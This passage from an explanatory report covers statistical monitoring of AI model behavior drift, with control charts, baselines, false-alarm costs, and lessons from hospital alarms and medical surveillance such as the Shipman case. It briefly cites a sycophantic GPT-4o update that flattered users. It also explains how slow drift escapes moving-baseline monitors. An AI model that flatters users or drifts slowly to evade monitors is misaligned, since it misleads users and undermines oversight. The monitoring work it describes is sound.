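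If the company adjusts for the mix of requests, it should split the reference data in two, as Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend for any chart based on a fitted model. It uses the earlier part to estimate how often the model refuses each type of request. It then uses those estimates to predict refusal rates in the later part, and sets its limits from how far the actual rates differ from the predictions. Using the same days for both steps would make the predictions look too accurate and the limits too narrow.

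### When the reference period already contains the fault

Suppose an unannounced update raised refusals from 2% to 2.5% on day 21 of the 30-day reference period, and nobody noticed. The recorded average rises to 2.17%, and the jump inflates the measured scatter. If the company calculates its limits from the ordinary standard deviation of the 30 readings, the upper limit is about 3.4%, compared with 2.94% for a clean baseline. Shewhart's chart then takes roughly four months to flag the higher rate, compared with about nine days with the clean baseline.

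Estimating scatter from the differences between consecutive readings avoids some of this damage. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Making data count* (2019), a guide to control charts for hospital managers, recommends this method. A single jump affects only one of those differences, but it affects the standard deviation of the whole series. The guide shows the same data with both kinds of limits, and only the limits based on consecutive differences reveal two dramatic changes. In the refusal example, those limits would cut the delay to about a month, though the average would still be wrong.

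No calculation helps if the fault was present throughout the reference period. The chart will treat 2.5% as normal and raise an alarm if someone later repairs the model. To find out whether the model was behaving well during that period, someone has to read a sample of its replies, check them against the specification, and compare them with replies from an earlier version if one is available.

### Fixed, moving and approved baselines

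A company can keep its original baseline, recalculate it continuously from recent data, or replace it only after approving a new release. The table compares these policies for the refusal example, using the previous 30 days as the moving baseline. The planned update raises refusals from 2% to 2.5% at once, and the slow decline in service raises them by 0.01 percentage points a day. The seasonal change affects only live traffic, because a probe set's questions stay the same.

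| Baseline | Planned update | Seasonal change in requests | Slow decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed** | Raises an alarm after about nine days and keeps raising alarms for as long as the update stays in service | Raises alarms during every flu season | Raises an alarm after about six weeks |
| **Moving** | Has less than an even chance of raising an alarm before it absorbs the change | May raise alarms when the season begins and again when it ends | Usually raises no alarm that stands out from ordinary false alarms |
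| **Replaced after an approved release** | Reports the change until approval, then measures from the new level | Raises alarms during every flu season | Raises an alarm after about six weeks, unless a new release resets the baseline first |

The moving baseline is bad at detecting the slow decline because it shifts along with the refusal rate. The average of the last 30 days is only about 0.16 percentage points below the current rate, or half a standard error, whether the decline began two months ago or two years ago. By the hundredth day, refusals have risen from 2% to 3%, and a typical reading is still well inside the limits.

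A moving baseline does have an advantage, since each new reading adds to the data used to set the limits. *Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning* (2022) notes that such updating reduces estimation error, but that undetected faults can contaminate the new estimates. Cautious learning switches between updating the estimates and holding them fixed, so that suspicious readings don't enter the baseline. This seems useful in the first months, when the estimates are poor, but it helps less with a decline so slow that no reading looks suspicious.

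None of these policies deals properly with flu season. Raising the baseline for the winter and lowering it in spring would also hide any real change in the model during those months. It is better to adjust for the mix of requests and leave the baseline where it is.

*Making data count* uses dice to show what goes wrong when people move a baseline too late or too early. The first 15 rolls of a die represent weekly numbers of successful treatments. Each of the next 12 rolls has 20 added to it, as if a new treatment had begun. The last three rolls use a die with only the faces 4, 5 and 6, and each has 10 added. The expected average is therefore 3.5, then 23.5, then 15. Compared with the original limits, all of the last 15 weeks look like an improvement, and the sharp fall in the final three is easy to miss. But recalculating the limits from only the first four weeks of the new treatment produces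 three false alarms in the weeks that follow.

The guide advises recalculating the limits only if a change is statistically significant, has been traced to a real change in the process, and has lasted for enough measurements. Zwetsloot and colleagues add that the old limits may still be good enough if the process has moved only slightly and the difference has no practical significance.

A customer of a closed model may struggle to meet the NHS guide's second condition, because they may never learn what the provider changed. Under the guide's rule, this customer should keep the old baseline. The chart would then stay in alarm indefinitely and might hide a further change, like the one in the last three weeks of the dice example. A sensible compromise is to start a provisional chart from the new level and keep the old one running, with a note that the first change remains unexplained.

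Replacing the baseline after each approved release fits best with how developers work, but whether this works depends on what the approval covers. OpenAI approved the sycophantic GPT-4o update, so a baseline reset automatically at launch would have recorded flattery as normal from the first day. The developer should compare the new version with the old baseline before approving it, and the approval should list the behavioral changes that the developer accepts. An unlisted rise in refusals would then remain unexplained after launch. Changes to servers or routing should not reset the baseline, because they aren't supposed to change behavior.

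### Agents that learn on the job

Choosing a baseline is harder for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, than for a model that answers single questions. In a November 2026 survey commissioned by the security vendor Abnormal AI, 46% of security professionals said they could not establish safe baselines for agents (Geller, 2026, *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents*). Pogorelec reports that about two in five respondents to the same survey rated their organizations very or extremely effective at establishing them. About half maintained baselines for agents, compared with 76% for user sign-ins.

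A vendor that sells monitoring has an interest in finding that companies need more of it. The respondents were also thinking mainly about intrusions and misuse, not refusal rates, and the split between "not at all" and "very" effective may partly reflect different ideas of what a baseline is. But as Pogorelec points out, an agent chooses its own steps, so whether an action is normal depends on the task it was given. One software company's security chief described AI activity that lasted only 30 seconds on a virtual machine, far too short for an agent to build up its own history. A baseline for such agents has to describe a type of task rather than an individual agent.

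Agents that remember what they learn create a further problem, because their behavior should change. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, studied this by simulating five agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, each with a memory of questions and answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers. The correct answers to the other 10 changed from time to time, as the answer to a question about the weather would. Each agent began with a different part of the information and had to learn the rest by asking the others.

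In a simulation by Helm and colleagues, agents that never replaced an answer they already had soon fell to about 20% accuracy, no better than chance, on questions whose correct answers changed. Agents that gave more weight to recent information did much better, so a change in answers was a sign the system was working in this simulation. At each step, Helm and colleagues reduced the behavior of all five agents to a single number, based on how similar their answers were to one another and to earlier ones. They plotted this number on two Shewhart charts.

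The first chart had fixed limits based on steps 100 to 300. As the agents went on learning, the readings drifted below the lower limit and the chart repeatedly raised alarms. The second chart recalculated its limits at every step from the previous 200 steps, and most readings stayed within them.

The alarms on the fixed chart, which Helm and colleagues call false, were unwelcome but accurate, because the agents' behavior had changed. The chart could not distinguish learning from deterioration, so an operator needs another measurement, such as accuracy on questions with known answers, to tell which has occurred.

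The moving chart had the opposite weakness. It can respond to a sudden lasting change only while its window still contains readings from before the change. After 200 steps, its alarm rate returns to normal even though the behavior hasn't changed back. When Helm and colleagues introduced a gradual change for the worse, the limits moved with the readings, and most readings stayed inside them while accuracy slowly declined. A moving baseline can therefore also miss hostile change if it is slow enough. Switching to a CUSUM doesn't fix this, because the CUSUM would still measure from the moving reference.

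Helm and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds for charts with fixed or moving limits. They suspect that no monitor can escape it entirely, but they haven't proved that. The proofs assume that readings are independent and stable when nothing is wrong, which they acknowledge wasn't true even in their simulation. They also calculated each step's number using data from later steps, which a live monitor wouldn't have. But even without the proofs or the simulation, a baseline that adapts to every gradual change can't reliably record gradual change.

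### Keeping the original baseline as well

A company can use the current baseline for daily alarms and keep the original for an occasional comparison over a longer period.

Suppose a developer releases five versions in a year, and each lowers the share of acceptable answers on self-interest by 2 percentage points, taking it from 95% to 85%. With Kaplan's 30 stems and reasoning turned on, the minimum detectable drift is about 3 points, so the developer would probably find nothing when comparing each version with the previous one. Even if the developer noticed a 2-point drop, it might reasonably consider the drop too small to matter. But if it compared the fifth version with the original using the same probe set, it would almost certainly detect the 10-point drop.

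The developer should make this comparison directly. Adding up five separately measured differences also combines their errors, so the margin of error is about 2.2 times (the square root of five) as large as for one direct comparison. A direct comparison requires either access to the original version or a saved set of its replies. Saving the replies is better than saving only their scores, because if the scoring model changes, the developer can score the old and new replies again with the same model.

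The original baseline is more useful for checking whether approved changes explain the total shift in behavior than as a daily alarm. After a year of deliberate improvements, almost every reading would be outside its limits, so the alarms would provide no new information. Suppose the pharmacy assistant's refusal rate has risen from 8% to 10.5% over five releases, and approved changes account for 1 percentage point. Nobody approved the other 1.5 points, which may have built up in steps too small to trigger an alarm.

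The total can also understate the change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out, as they partly did in GPT-4's medical answers. The long comparison should therefore include individual replies as well as averages.

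## What false alarms cost

Even with a good baseline, a company using a drift monitor can mistake ordinary variation for a change or dismiss a real change as normal.

*Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited* (Olsen, 2007) describes a classroom exercise that shows both false alarms and missed problems. About sixty business students each get a small bag of M&Ms and count the red ones, which represent defects. Olsen rewards the students with the fewest and scolds those with the most, although nearly all the differences are due to chance. Three students secretly get larger bags, which are a special cause of variation. The control chart from a 2003 class detected only one of those three bags.

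### Deming's funnel

Treating chance as a change wastes time, and it does more harm if someone then "corrects" the process. The statistician W. Edwards Deming taught this with an experiment that he credited to a colleague, Lloyd Nelson. Someone drops a marble through a funnel aimed at a target, marks where it comes to rest, and repeats. Pyzdek, in *Tampering effects and diagnosis*, quotes Deming's four rules for what to do between drops:

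1. Leave the funnel alone.
2. Move the funnel from its current position by the size of the last error, in the opposite direction.
3. Place the funnel as far from the target as the last marble landed, but on the opposite side.
4. Place the funnel over the spot where the last marble landed.

Rule 2 sounds sensible, and when Olsen's volunteer fires a toy dart too far to the right, some of the class always call out to aim left. But it doubles the variance. If eₖ is the random part of drop k, with variance σ², the error under rule 1 is simply eₖ. Under rule 2, the previous correction has left the funnel at −eₖ₋₁, measured from the target, so the error is

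zₖ = eₖ − eₖ₋₁

and its variance is σ² + σ² = 2σ². The typical miss is 41% larger. The last marble's bad luck wasn't going to repeat itself, so correcting for it only adds an old error to the new one. Rules 3 and 4 are worse, because the variance grows with every drop. Under rule 3 the marbles swing from side to side in ever wider arcs, and under rule 4 they wander away from the target.

If the company with 2,000 probes a day edited its system prompt every evening to offset that day's deviation from 2% refusals, the measured rate would vary more, even if every edit worked exactly as intended. The standard deviation would rise from 0.31 to 0.44 percentage points, and the rate would cross Shewhart's limits on about one day in 30 instead of one in 370. Customers would be worse off too, because the true refusal rate, which was 2% every day before the edits, would now vary by about 0.3 points.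 Real edits would also have side effects, as Anthropic's limit on reply length did.

Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objects that such situations are uncommon in the continuous process industries, where active adjustment has worked very well for decades. The objection is consistent with the experiment because the effect of adjusting depends on how successive errors are related. If ρ is the correlation between one unadjusted error and the next, the variance under rule 2 is 2(1 − ρ)σ². Adjusting therefore doubles the variance when ρ = 0, leaves it unchanged when ρ = 0.5, and reduces it by 80% when ρ = 0.9. A tank that is too hot now will probably be too hot in a minute, so turning down the heat helps. An operator can calculate the same correlation from a model's daily readings before deciding whether to make small corrections.

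A stable process can still improve if someone changes the process itself. In the Deming Institute's *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)*, volunteers fired a catapult at a target. Their shots varied most when they adjusted after each one. Holding the catapult still and firing it the same way every time reduced the variation significantly.

### Two hundred charts

The more measures a company tracks, the more false alarms it gets. Suppose it tracks 200 measures of a model's behavior and checks each one daily on a Shewhart chart with limits at three standard errors. An unchanged measure falls outside its limits on 0.27% of days, or about once a year. Across all the charts, there are 200 × 0.0027 = 0.54 false alarms a day, or 197 a year. If ten real changes occur during the year and the charts detect eight, only 8 of the 205 alarms are real, or about 4%. At half a day per investigation,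 checking all the alarms takes about 100 working days a year.

The table compares ways of reducing this burden. The delay is the average time to detect a change of two standard errors in a single measure. The third column assumes that every method still catches eight of the ten changes, which makes the slow methods look better than they are.

| Method | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real | Delay (days) |
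|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart limits at 3 standard errors | 197 | 4% | 6.3 |
| Shewhart limits at 4.35 standard errors | 1 | 89% | 107 |
| Twenty charts, each averaging ten measures | 20 | 29% | 110 |
| Two days in a row beyond 3 standard errors | 0.3 | 97% | 46 |
| Two days in a row beyond 2 standard errors | 74 | 10% | 6.0 |
| False discovery rate of 10% each day | 37 | 18% | 14 |
| CUSUM with a threshold of 5 | 157 | 5% | 4.0 |
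| CUSUM with a threshold of 10 | 1 | 89% | 7.2 |
| Limits at 3 standard errors, then a larger retest the same day | 4 or 5 | 64% | 6.5 |

Grouping related measures works well when they move together. If all ten measures in a group shift by two standard errors, their average shifts by more than six of its own standard errors, and the chart will almost certainly raise an alarm on the first day. But if only one measure shifts, the other nine dilute the change, and detection takes months. Kaplan found this weakness in a single overall score when he averaged seven traits.

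Requiring a second day outside the limits before raising an alarm suits drift, because drift lasts. This is slow with the usual limits, but also narrowing them to two standard errors cuts false alarms by more than half compared with the ordinary chart, with no extra delay for a change of this size. The calculation assumes that each day's random error is independent of the last. If a slow server affects the readings all week, a second unusual day adds little evidence.

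**Controlling the false discovery rate** means limiting the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The standard method, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, starts by calculating a p-value for each measure, the chance that an unchanged measure would deviate at least that far. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i ÷ m) × q

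where i is the position in the list, m is the number of measures and q is the target rate. Every measure up to that position raises an alarm. With 200 measures and a target of 10%, a measure that deviates alone needs a p-value below 0.0005, or about 3.5 standard errors. If thirty measures deviate together, 2.4 standard errors is enough for all of them. The method is therefore good at detecting an update that changes many behaviors at once.

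The 10% is the chance of at least one false alarm on a day when nothing has changed, though a company could easily misread it as the share of alarms that are false. At that rate, the company would have false alarms on about 37 days a year, compared with eight real detections. To keep the false share near 10% over a whole year, it could have only about one false alarm, which requires limits as wide as those in the second row.

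The CUSUM offers a much better tradeoff. Doubling its threshold from 5 to 10 cuts false alarms from 157 a year to about one and delays detection by only three days, though for a change of one standard error the average delay rises from about 10 days to 20. This is because the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. The result depends on accurate baselines. If every recorded baseline were off by a quarter of a standard error, the higher threshold would give about 35 false alarms a year.

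A company can also repeat a language model's measurement immediately, an option few factories have. In the last row, each alarm triggers a retest with four times the usual number of probes, and the company investigates only if the new reading deviates in the same direction by at least two of its own, smaller standard errors. If each measure has its own probes, the retests add only about 1% to the total number of probes. They remove false alarms caused by chance in the sample, but not those caused by a wrong baseline or a server problem that lasts all day.

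### Known attacks and unusual behavior

Computer security has faced the same choice between rules and baselines for decades. A signature detector looks for known attack patterns, much as a rule checker looks for breaches of policy. An anomaly detector learns what is normal for a user or machine and flags departures from it, as a drift monitor does. Axelsson notes in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that anomaly detectors could catch new attacks and abuses that are hard to write into a policy. An attacker may also be able to gradually train them to treat hostile activity as normal, which is also the danger of a moving baseline.

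Axelsson asked what share of alarms would be real. If I is an intrusion and A is an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives

P(I | A) = P(I)P(A | I) ÷ [P(I)P(A | I) + P(not I)P(A | not I)]

He imagined a small network that records a million log entries a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten entries, so one entry in 50,000 is part of an intrusion. If a detector catches every intrusion and flags one in 100,000 harmless entries, 66% of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, that figure falls slightly, to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even if the detector catches every intrusion. When a monitor is meant to detect something rare, reducing false alarms matters far more than catching the last few cases.

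Axelsson then compared this requirement with published test results. The anomaly detectors' false-alarm rates were at least ten times too high, while the best signature detectors came close to meeting it. The evidence was thin, as he found only one suitable study of anomaly detectors. In the largest test of signature detectors, performance fell sharply on attacks that were new to them. He also relied on assumed figures for the number of intrusions.

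Ten years later, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why anomaly detection was so widely studied but rarely used by operators. Machine learning is better at recognizing things similar to its training examples than at finding new things that matter. Network traffic varies enormously even when nothing is wrong, and good test data are scarce. Errors also matter more in security. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses little, but a security analyst may spend hours on a false alarm. Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between finding something unusual and knowing what it means for the operator. They still recommended anomaly detection for narrow, well-understood tasks.

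Operators have since widely adopted baselines for at least one narrow task. Most organizations in Abnormal AI's survey had them for user sign-ins. Sign-ins are fairly regular, and a company can often check an odd one by asking the user. Detectors based on neural networks still have trouble with traffic unlike their training data, and some researchers now attach a confidence score to each decision to flag unfamiliar inputs. The semantic gap has also narrowed a little, because a monitor like the one Zhou and colleagues built can describe a change in the form of readable questions.

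Drift is easier to confirm than the comparison with security suggests. An intrusion may leave only ten log entries, but a lasting change in a model affects new replies every day, so a monitor can keep collecting evidence and repeat its measurements. Axelsson acknowledges that his scenario fits less well when someone uses a stolen account, because the intruder leaves a longer trail. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. Waiting is safer when a model starts refusing slightly more often than when an intruder may already be copying files.

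### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

The calculations so far assume that people investigate the eightieth false alarm as carefully as the first. Axelsson doubted this, because studies of power stations, mills and ships suggested to him that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its signals are false. He knew of no experiments on this in computer security, but there is better data on how hospital staff respond to false alarms.

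*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every monitor alarm in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, over 31 days. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per occupied bed per day. Four nurse researchers checked 12,671 alarms that warned of any of six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found 88.8% were false.

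One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal in most of the electrode readings, accounted for 45% of the alarms that were checked. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were too. Another patient had a persistent irregular rhythm and a heart rate averaging 130 to 135, just above the hospital's default limit of 130. Nobody adjusted the limits, and the monitor raised 211 alarms an hour for six days. Raising the heart rate limit to 150 and silencing the rhythm alarm would have stopped most of them.

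True alarms were often useless too. There were 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of these episodes lasted the 30 seconds that treatment guidelines require, and all 12 were life-threatening. A 30-second delay would have removed 93% of the alarms, but the patients who needed help would have waited half a minute for it. A delay was easier to justify for alarms about reduced blood flow to the heart, because doctors define that condition as a change lasting at least a minute, and 91% of the alarms ended sooner.

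Other studies report different shares of false alarms, partly because they count different things. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites one study in which only 15.3% of alarms were false. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that less than 23% of alarms call for action. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* counts both correct alarms and alarms that called for action in a children's hospital. In intensive care, 75.6% of alarms correctly described the patient's condition, but only 12.9% called for action. On an ordinary ward, the figures were 38.9% and 1.0%. Drift alarms need both counts too, because a model's behavior may have changed without needing correction.

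The children's hospital researchers filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients. For important alarms that sounded when no staff were in the room, they compared the nurse's response time with the number of alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours that had needed no action.

| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Response time in intensive care | Response time on the ward |
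|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

These averages come from a statistical model, and the study was too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or how ill the patients were. A nurse whose patient sets off many alarms may also be busier. The pattern fits alarm fatigue but doesn't prove it. Investigators have also attributed at least one death partly to alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues describe a patient whose monitor raised several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest. No one working on the unit that day remembered hearing the alarms.

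An engineer who gets one drift alarm every two days faces far fewer alarms than a nurse who hears 187 from each bed, so we can't use the hospital figures to predict how quickly the engineer would stop paying attention. But if only 4% of alarms are real, the engineer could go weeks without seeing a real one.

### Alarm limits from another model

An alarm tuned on one model may work poorly on the next. The alarm rules in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* transferred poorly from GPT-4o mini to Llama and Gemma. The rule that caught more of the drifting conversations was a threshold on logical coherence, which is how rarely consecutive reasoning steps contradict each other.

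For Llama, the coherence rule did little better than chance, flagging 61% of drifting conversations and 50% of stable ones. Its alarms would be even less reliable in practice if few conversations drifted. If one in ten did, only about 12% of its alarms would be correct for Llama and about 28% for Gemma.

The other rule was a CUSUM (cumulative sum) test on accuracy. A redesigned version measured each conversation against its own first 30 turns. With Llama, it caught 14 of 18 drifting conversations, up from 6 for the original, and with GPT-4o mini it caught 13 of 18. But the same threshold still produced different false alarm rates on the two models, with none in 12 stable conversations with GPT-4o mini and three in 12 with Llama.

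Drift is hard to detect partly because a single conversation contains little evidence. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly and a monitor checks the average of 20 answers once. With a 5% chance of a false alarm, accuracy has to drop by about 24 percentage points for the monitor to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If the monitor checks after each of 67 turns and divides the same 5% among those checks, the smallest detectable drop rises to 38 points. The actual drifts were 10 to 30 points. Combining 18 conversations lowers the threshold for repeated checks to 9 points.

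Combining conversations also gave promising results with the real models, where a CUSUM on groups of six detected every type of drift in both Llama and Gemma. But only two stable groups were available for each model, and a detector that raises no alarm on two groups could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. Even 12 groups without an alarm would only rule out rates above 22%. A company that tests its detector on only a few stable periods will therefore learn very little about its false-alarm rate.

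These experiments concern drift within long conversations on arithmetic-like tasks, and none of the models was among the strongest available. Monitoring a model from one day to the next should be easier, because a company can collect thousands of fresh answers. But limits set for one version may not suit the next, since Kaplan found that a score's normal variation can differ several-fold between models and settings.

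### Choosing limits by their cost

Setting the limits at three standard errors is a convention. In 1956, Acheson Duncan proposed calculating them from costs instead. He modeled a Shewhart chart to find the sample size, time between samples and width of the limits that together minimize the expected cost. *An economic Shewhart control chart adjustment strategy for the twenty-first century* sorts the costs into four groups: sampling, false alarms, responding to true alarms, and the substandard goods that a factory produces before it corrects a fault. Goel, Jain and Wu (1968), in *An Algorithm for the Determination of the Economic Design of X-Charts*, showed how to find the exact minimum and how much the cost rises if the settings are slightly off.

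A simplified version works for drift. The yearly cost that depends on the alarm threshold is

C = (F × number of false alarms) + (D × number of real changes × average delay)

where F is the cost of investigating a false alarm and D is the harm done by each day that a real change goes unnoticed. Take the company with 200 measures and ten real changes a year, all of two standard errors, and suppose that F is $500 and D is $1,000. For three CUSUM thresholds, the costs are roughly as follows:

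| Threshold | False alarms a year | Delay (days) | Cost of false alarms | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 157 | 4.0 | $79,000 | $40,000 | $119,000 |
| 7.5 | 13 | 5.6 | $6,000 | $56,000 | $62,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 7.2 | $500 | $72,000 | $73,000 |

The best threshold is about 7.5. The usual setting of 5 suits one chart but costs almost twice as much when there are 200.

Nobody knows what a day of slightly more frequent refusals costs, but in this example a rough guess is good enough to choose a threshold, provided it is right to within a factor of ten or so. If the harm is $10,000 a day and the company had assumed $1,000, the best threshold drops only to about 5.1 and the alarm comes about a day and a half sooner. By using the threshold for $1,000, the company would pay about 20% more than the minimum.

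The cost of sampling determines how often to measure. In an example from *The Bayesian process control with multiple assignable causes*, more frequent sampling is always better when samples are free, and the best interval between samples lengthens as they become more expensive. Automated probes are cheap, so a company should usually spend more on them before it accepts more false alarms or a longer delay in detecting drift.

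Later work extended Duncan's model to other charts. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses a general cost formula that Lorenzen and Vance published in 1986. *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts* (2017) argues that this formula is wrong for charts such as the CUSUM and EWMA, which use information from earlier samples. A company with an unusual chart can instead simulate its monitor and add up the costs.

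A more practical weakness is that simple cost models assign the same cost to every false alarm. If people respond more slowly after many false alarms, as the children's hospital study suggests, each one also delays the response to real changes. Economic statistical design partly addresses this by minimizing cost while requiring a minimum average run length when nothing has changed. A company can also underestimate the cost of missed changes. It pays its engineers to investigate false alarms, but its customers bear much of the harm from a missed change, so a threshold based only on the company's own expenses will be too high.

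## What medical surveillance has learned

Some patients die after heart surgery even when the team does everything right, so a single death rarely shows that anyone broke a rule. A surgeon whose patients die twice as often as expected can go on operating for years, with a reasonable explanation for each death. Hospitals and regulators therefore count deaths and compare the total with the expected number.

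Raw death rates are a poor basis for that comparison because patients differ. In *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate* (1998), Poloniecki, Valencia and Littlejohns found that the average risk score of heart surgery patients ranged from 8.7 to 10.6 from year to year, far more than chance would produce. The observed odds of dying can also be one and a half times as high in one year as in another by chance alone, so they saw limited value in ranking hospitals by death rate.

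Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, studied 6,994 heart operations at one British center between 1992 and 1998. Within 30 days of surgery, 2.5% of trainee surgeons' patients died, compared with 6.6% for the center as a whole. But the trainees got the straightforward cases, and if an operation ran into serious trouble, a senior surgeon took over and the case went on the senior surgeon's record.

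### Adjusting the CUSUM for each patient's risk

Steiner and colleagues kept the CUSUM's running total but made the size of each step depend on the patient:

1. Before the operation, estimate the patient's risk of death, p. They calculated it from the Parsonnet score, X, which gives points for age, diabetes, kidney function and other risk factors:

   ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = −3.68 + 0.077X

A formula fitted to the 2,218 operations of 1992 and 1993 converts each patient's score into a risk of death, p. The article prints the formula's coefficient as 0.77, but only 0.077 gives the risks it quotes, from 2.5% for a score of 0 to 86% for a score of 71. The method was set to detect a doubling of every patient's odds of death, p ÷ (1 − p). After each operation, it adds ln(2 ÷ (1 + p)) to a running total if the patient died, or ln(1 ÷ (1 + p)) if the patient survived. The amount added is the logarithm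 of how many times as likely that outcome would be with doubled odds as with normal ones. The total is reset to zero if it falls below zero, and an alarm is raised if it reaches 4.5.

Here are the scores for two patients:

| | Low-risk patient | High-risk patient |
|---|---|---|
| Parsonnet score | 0 | 50 |
| Predicted risk of death | 2.5% | 54% |
| Risk if the odds doubled | 4.8% | 70% |
| Change in the total after a death | +0.67 | +0.26 |
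| Change in the total after survival | −0.024 | −0.43 |

It takes about 28 low-risk survivors to bring the total back down after a low-risk patient dies, but after a high-risk patient dies, one survivor with the same risk more than cancels the death. If the total starts at zero, seven deaths in a row among low-risk patients would trigger an alarm, compared with 18 among high-risk patients.

With the threshold at 4.5, the chart gives a false alarm about once every 9,600 patients, or every nine years at this center. If the odds of death double, it raises an alarm after 215 patients on average, or about 11 weeks. A CUSUM that simply adds up actual minus expected deaths takes 485 patients. Many surgeons use a similar display because it is easy to read, and Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, recommend that they also run the risk-adjusted CUSUM in the background.

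Steiner and colleagues charted two surgical records with and without risk adjustment. Without it, the trainees' chart signaled unusually good results in early 1995, and an experienced surgeon's chart signaled unusually bad ones in late 1994. With adjustment, neither chart signaled. When they varied the data behind the risk formula, the trainees' chart still did not signal, but the result for the experienced surgeon was less certain.

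A second chart was used to detect a halving of the odds of death. If surgery improves and nobody updates the predictions, they will overestimate deaths, and the main chart will be slower to detect a later decline in surgical performance. A monitor for an AI model would have the same problem if its baseline predated an improvement in the model.

The Parsonnet score, a surgical risk formula, leaves out lung disease and the technical difficulty of a patient's arteries, partly because a surgeon could exaggerate them, knowingly or not, and so always appear to do better than predicted. Steiner and colleagues therefore want an independent clinician to review the cases that led to an alarm. The clinician may find a risk factor that the formula missed, or poor care by someone other than the surgeon.

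### Bristol and Shipman

Two British scandals let statisticians ask when such a chart would have raised an alarm. *Shewhart's Forgotten Lessons*, a 2001 article in *The Lancet*, used both scandals to argue that medicine should adopt Shewhart's distinction between common and special causes.

One case was children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. Stephen Bolsin, an anesthetist, told the Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry that he had become concerned about open-heart surgery there soon after his appointment in September 1988. Spiegelhalter (1999) reviewed the available data from 1984 to March 1995 for the inquiry and compared Bristol with other specialist centers.

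Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, later applied a close relative of the CUSUM to operations on babies under a year old. With reasonable limits, it could have raised an alarm once the 1991 national register of heart surgery came out. A colleague in the operating room had therefore noticed something before the chart would have shown it, much as testers and users noticed changes in chatbots before any measurement detected them. But the chart would have provided evidence that was harder to explain away. The same test found nothing unusual in a team of London heart surgeons, but one team is too few to estimate how often the test would raise false alarms about sound units.

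The other case was Harold Shipman, a general practitioner (GP) who murdered more than 200 patients, most of them elderly, between 1975 and 1998. The police caught him only because he forged a will badly. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes what the available data could have revealed.

Richard Baker, who reviewed Shipman's practice for the government, compared the death certificates Shipman signed with those signed by other local GPs. For patients over 64 who died at home or in the practice, he estimated 224 excess deaths, almost exactly the number of victims of that age that a public inquiry later confirmed. A CUSUM could in theory have raised an alarm at the end of 1985, 13 years before Shipman's arrest, but nobody was collecting death rates for individual GPs.

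Researchers at Imperial College London tried a more realistic test, using routine records of registered patients that went back only to 1993. They ran cumulative sum (CUSUM) charts for 1,009 GPs up to 1999. Death rates varied more than 30-fold between GPs, even after adjustment for patients' ages. Twelve GPs crossed the threshold, including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their rates.

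Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues found that the alarm for Shipman would have come in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data and on whom they compared him with. These choices mattered more than any refinement of the chart. In a statement to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later public inquiry into the deaths of babies at an English hospital, a witness estimated from the Imperial analysis that an alarm would have come about 18 months before anyone raised concerns. The witness added that the alarm alone would not have shown that Shipman was a murderer.

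There were eleven false signals among 1,009 doctors. England and Wales had about 27,000 GPs, so at the same rate a national system would have falsely flagged roughly 290 doctors besides Shipman over seven years.

Clearing even a few of the 11 GPs took a lot of work. *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) examined five of them, whose patients had died at 1.45 to 2.39 times the local rate after adjustment for age and sex. More than a third of the deaths had occurred in nursing homes, compared with about a tenth nationally. Two experienced GPs read the notes of 153 patients and found no evidence of poor practice, although in 39 cases the notes contained too little information for either of them to say whether they would have signed the death certificate.

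Billett and colleagues concluded that nursing homes were the most likely explanation, but they saw a problem with stopping there. Care in some nursing homes is poor, and nobody had worked out how many deaths to expect in a good one. Investigators who find an explanation for a high rate can therefore stop too early.

### Baselines for seasons and outbreaks

Public health agencies monitor weekly counts of infections, and many infections are seasonal. A number of flu cases that is normal in winter would be alarming in July. The Farrington method, which Paddy Farrington and colleagues published in 1996 for use in England and Wales, accounts for this by comparing each week's count with counts from the same time of year in the past.

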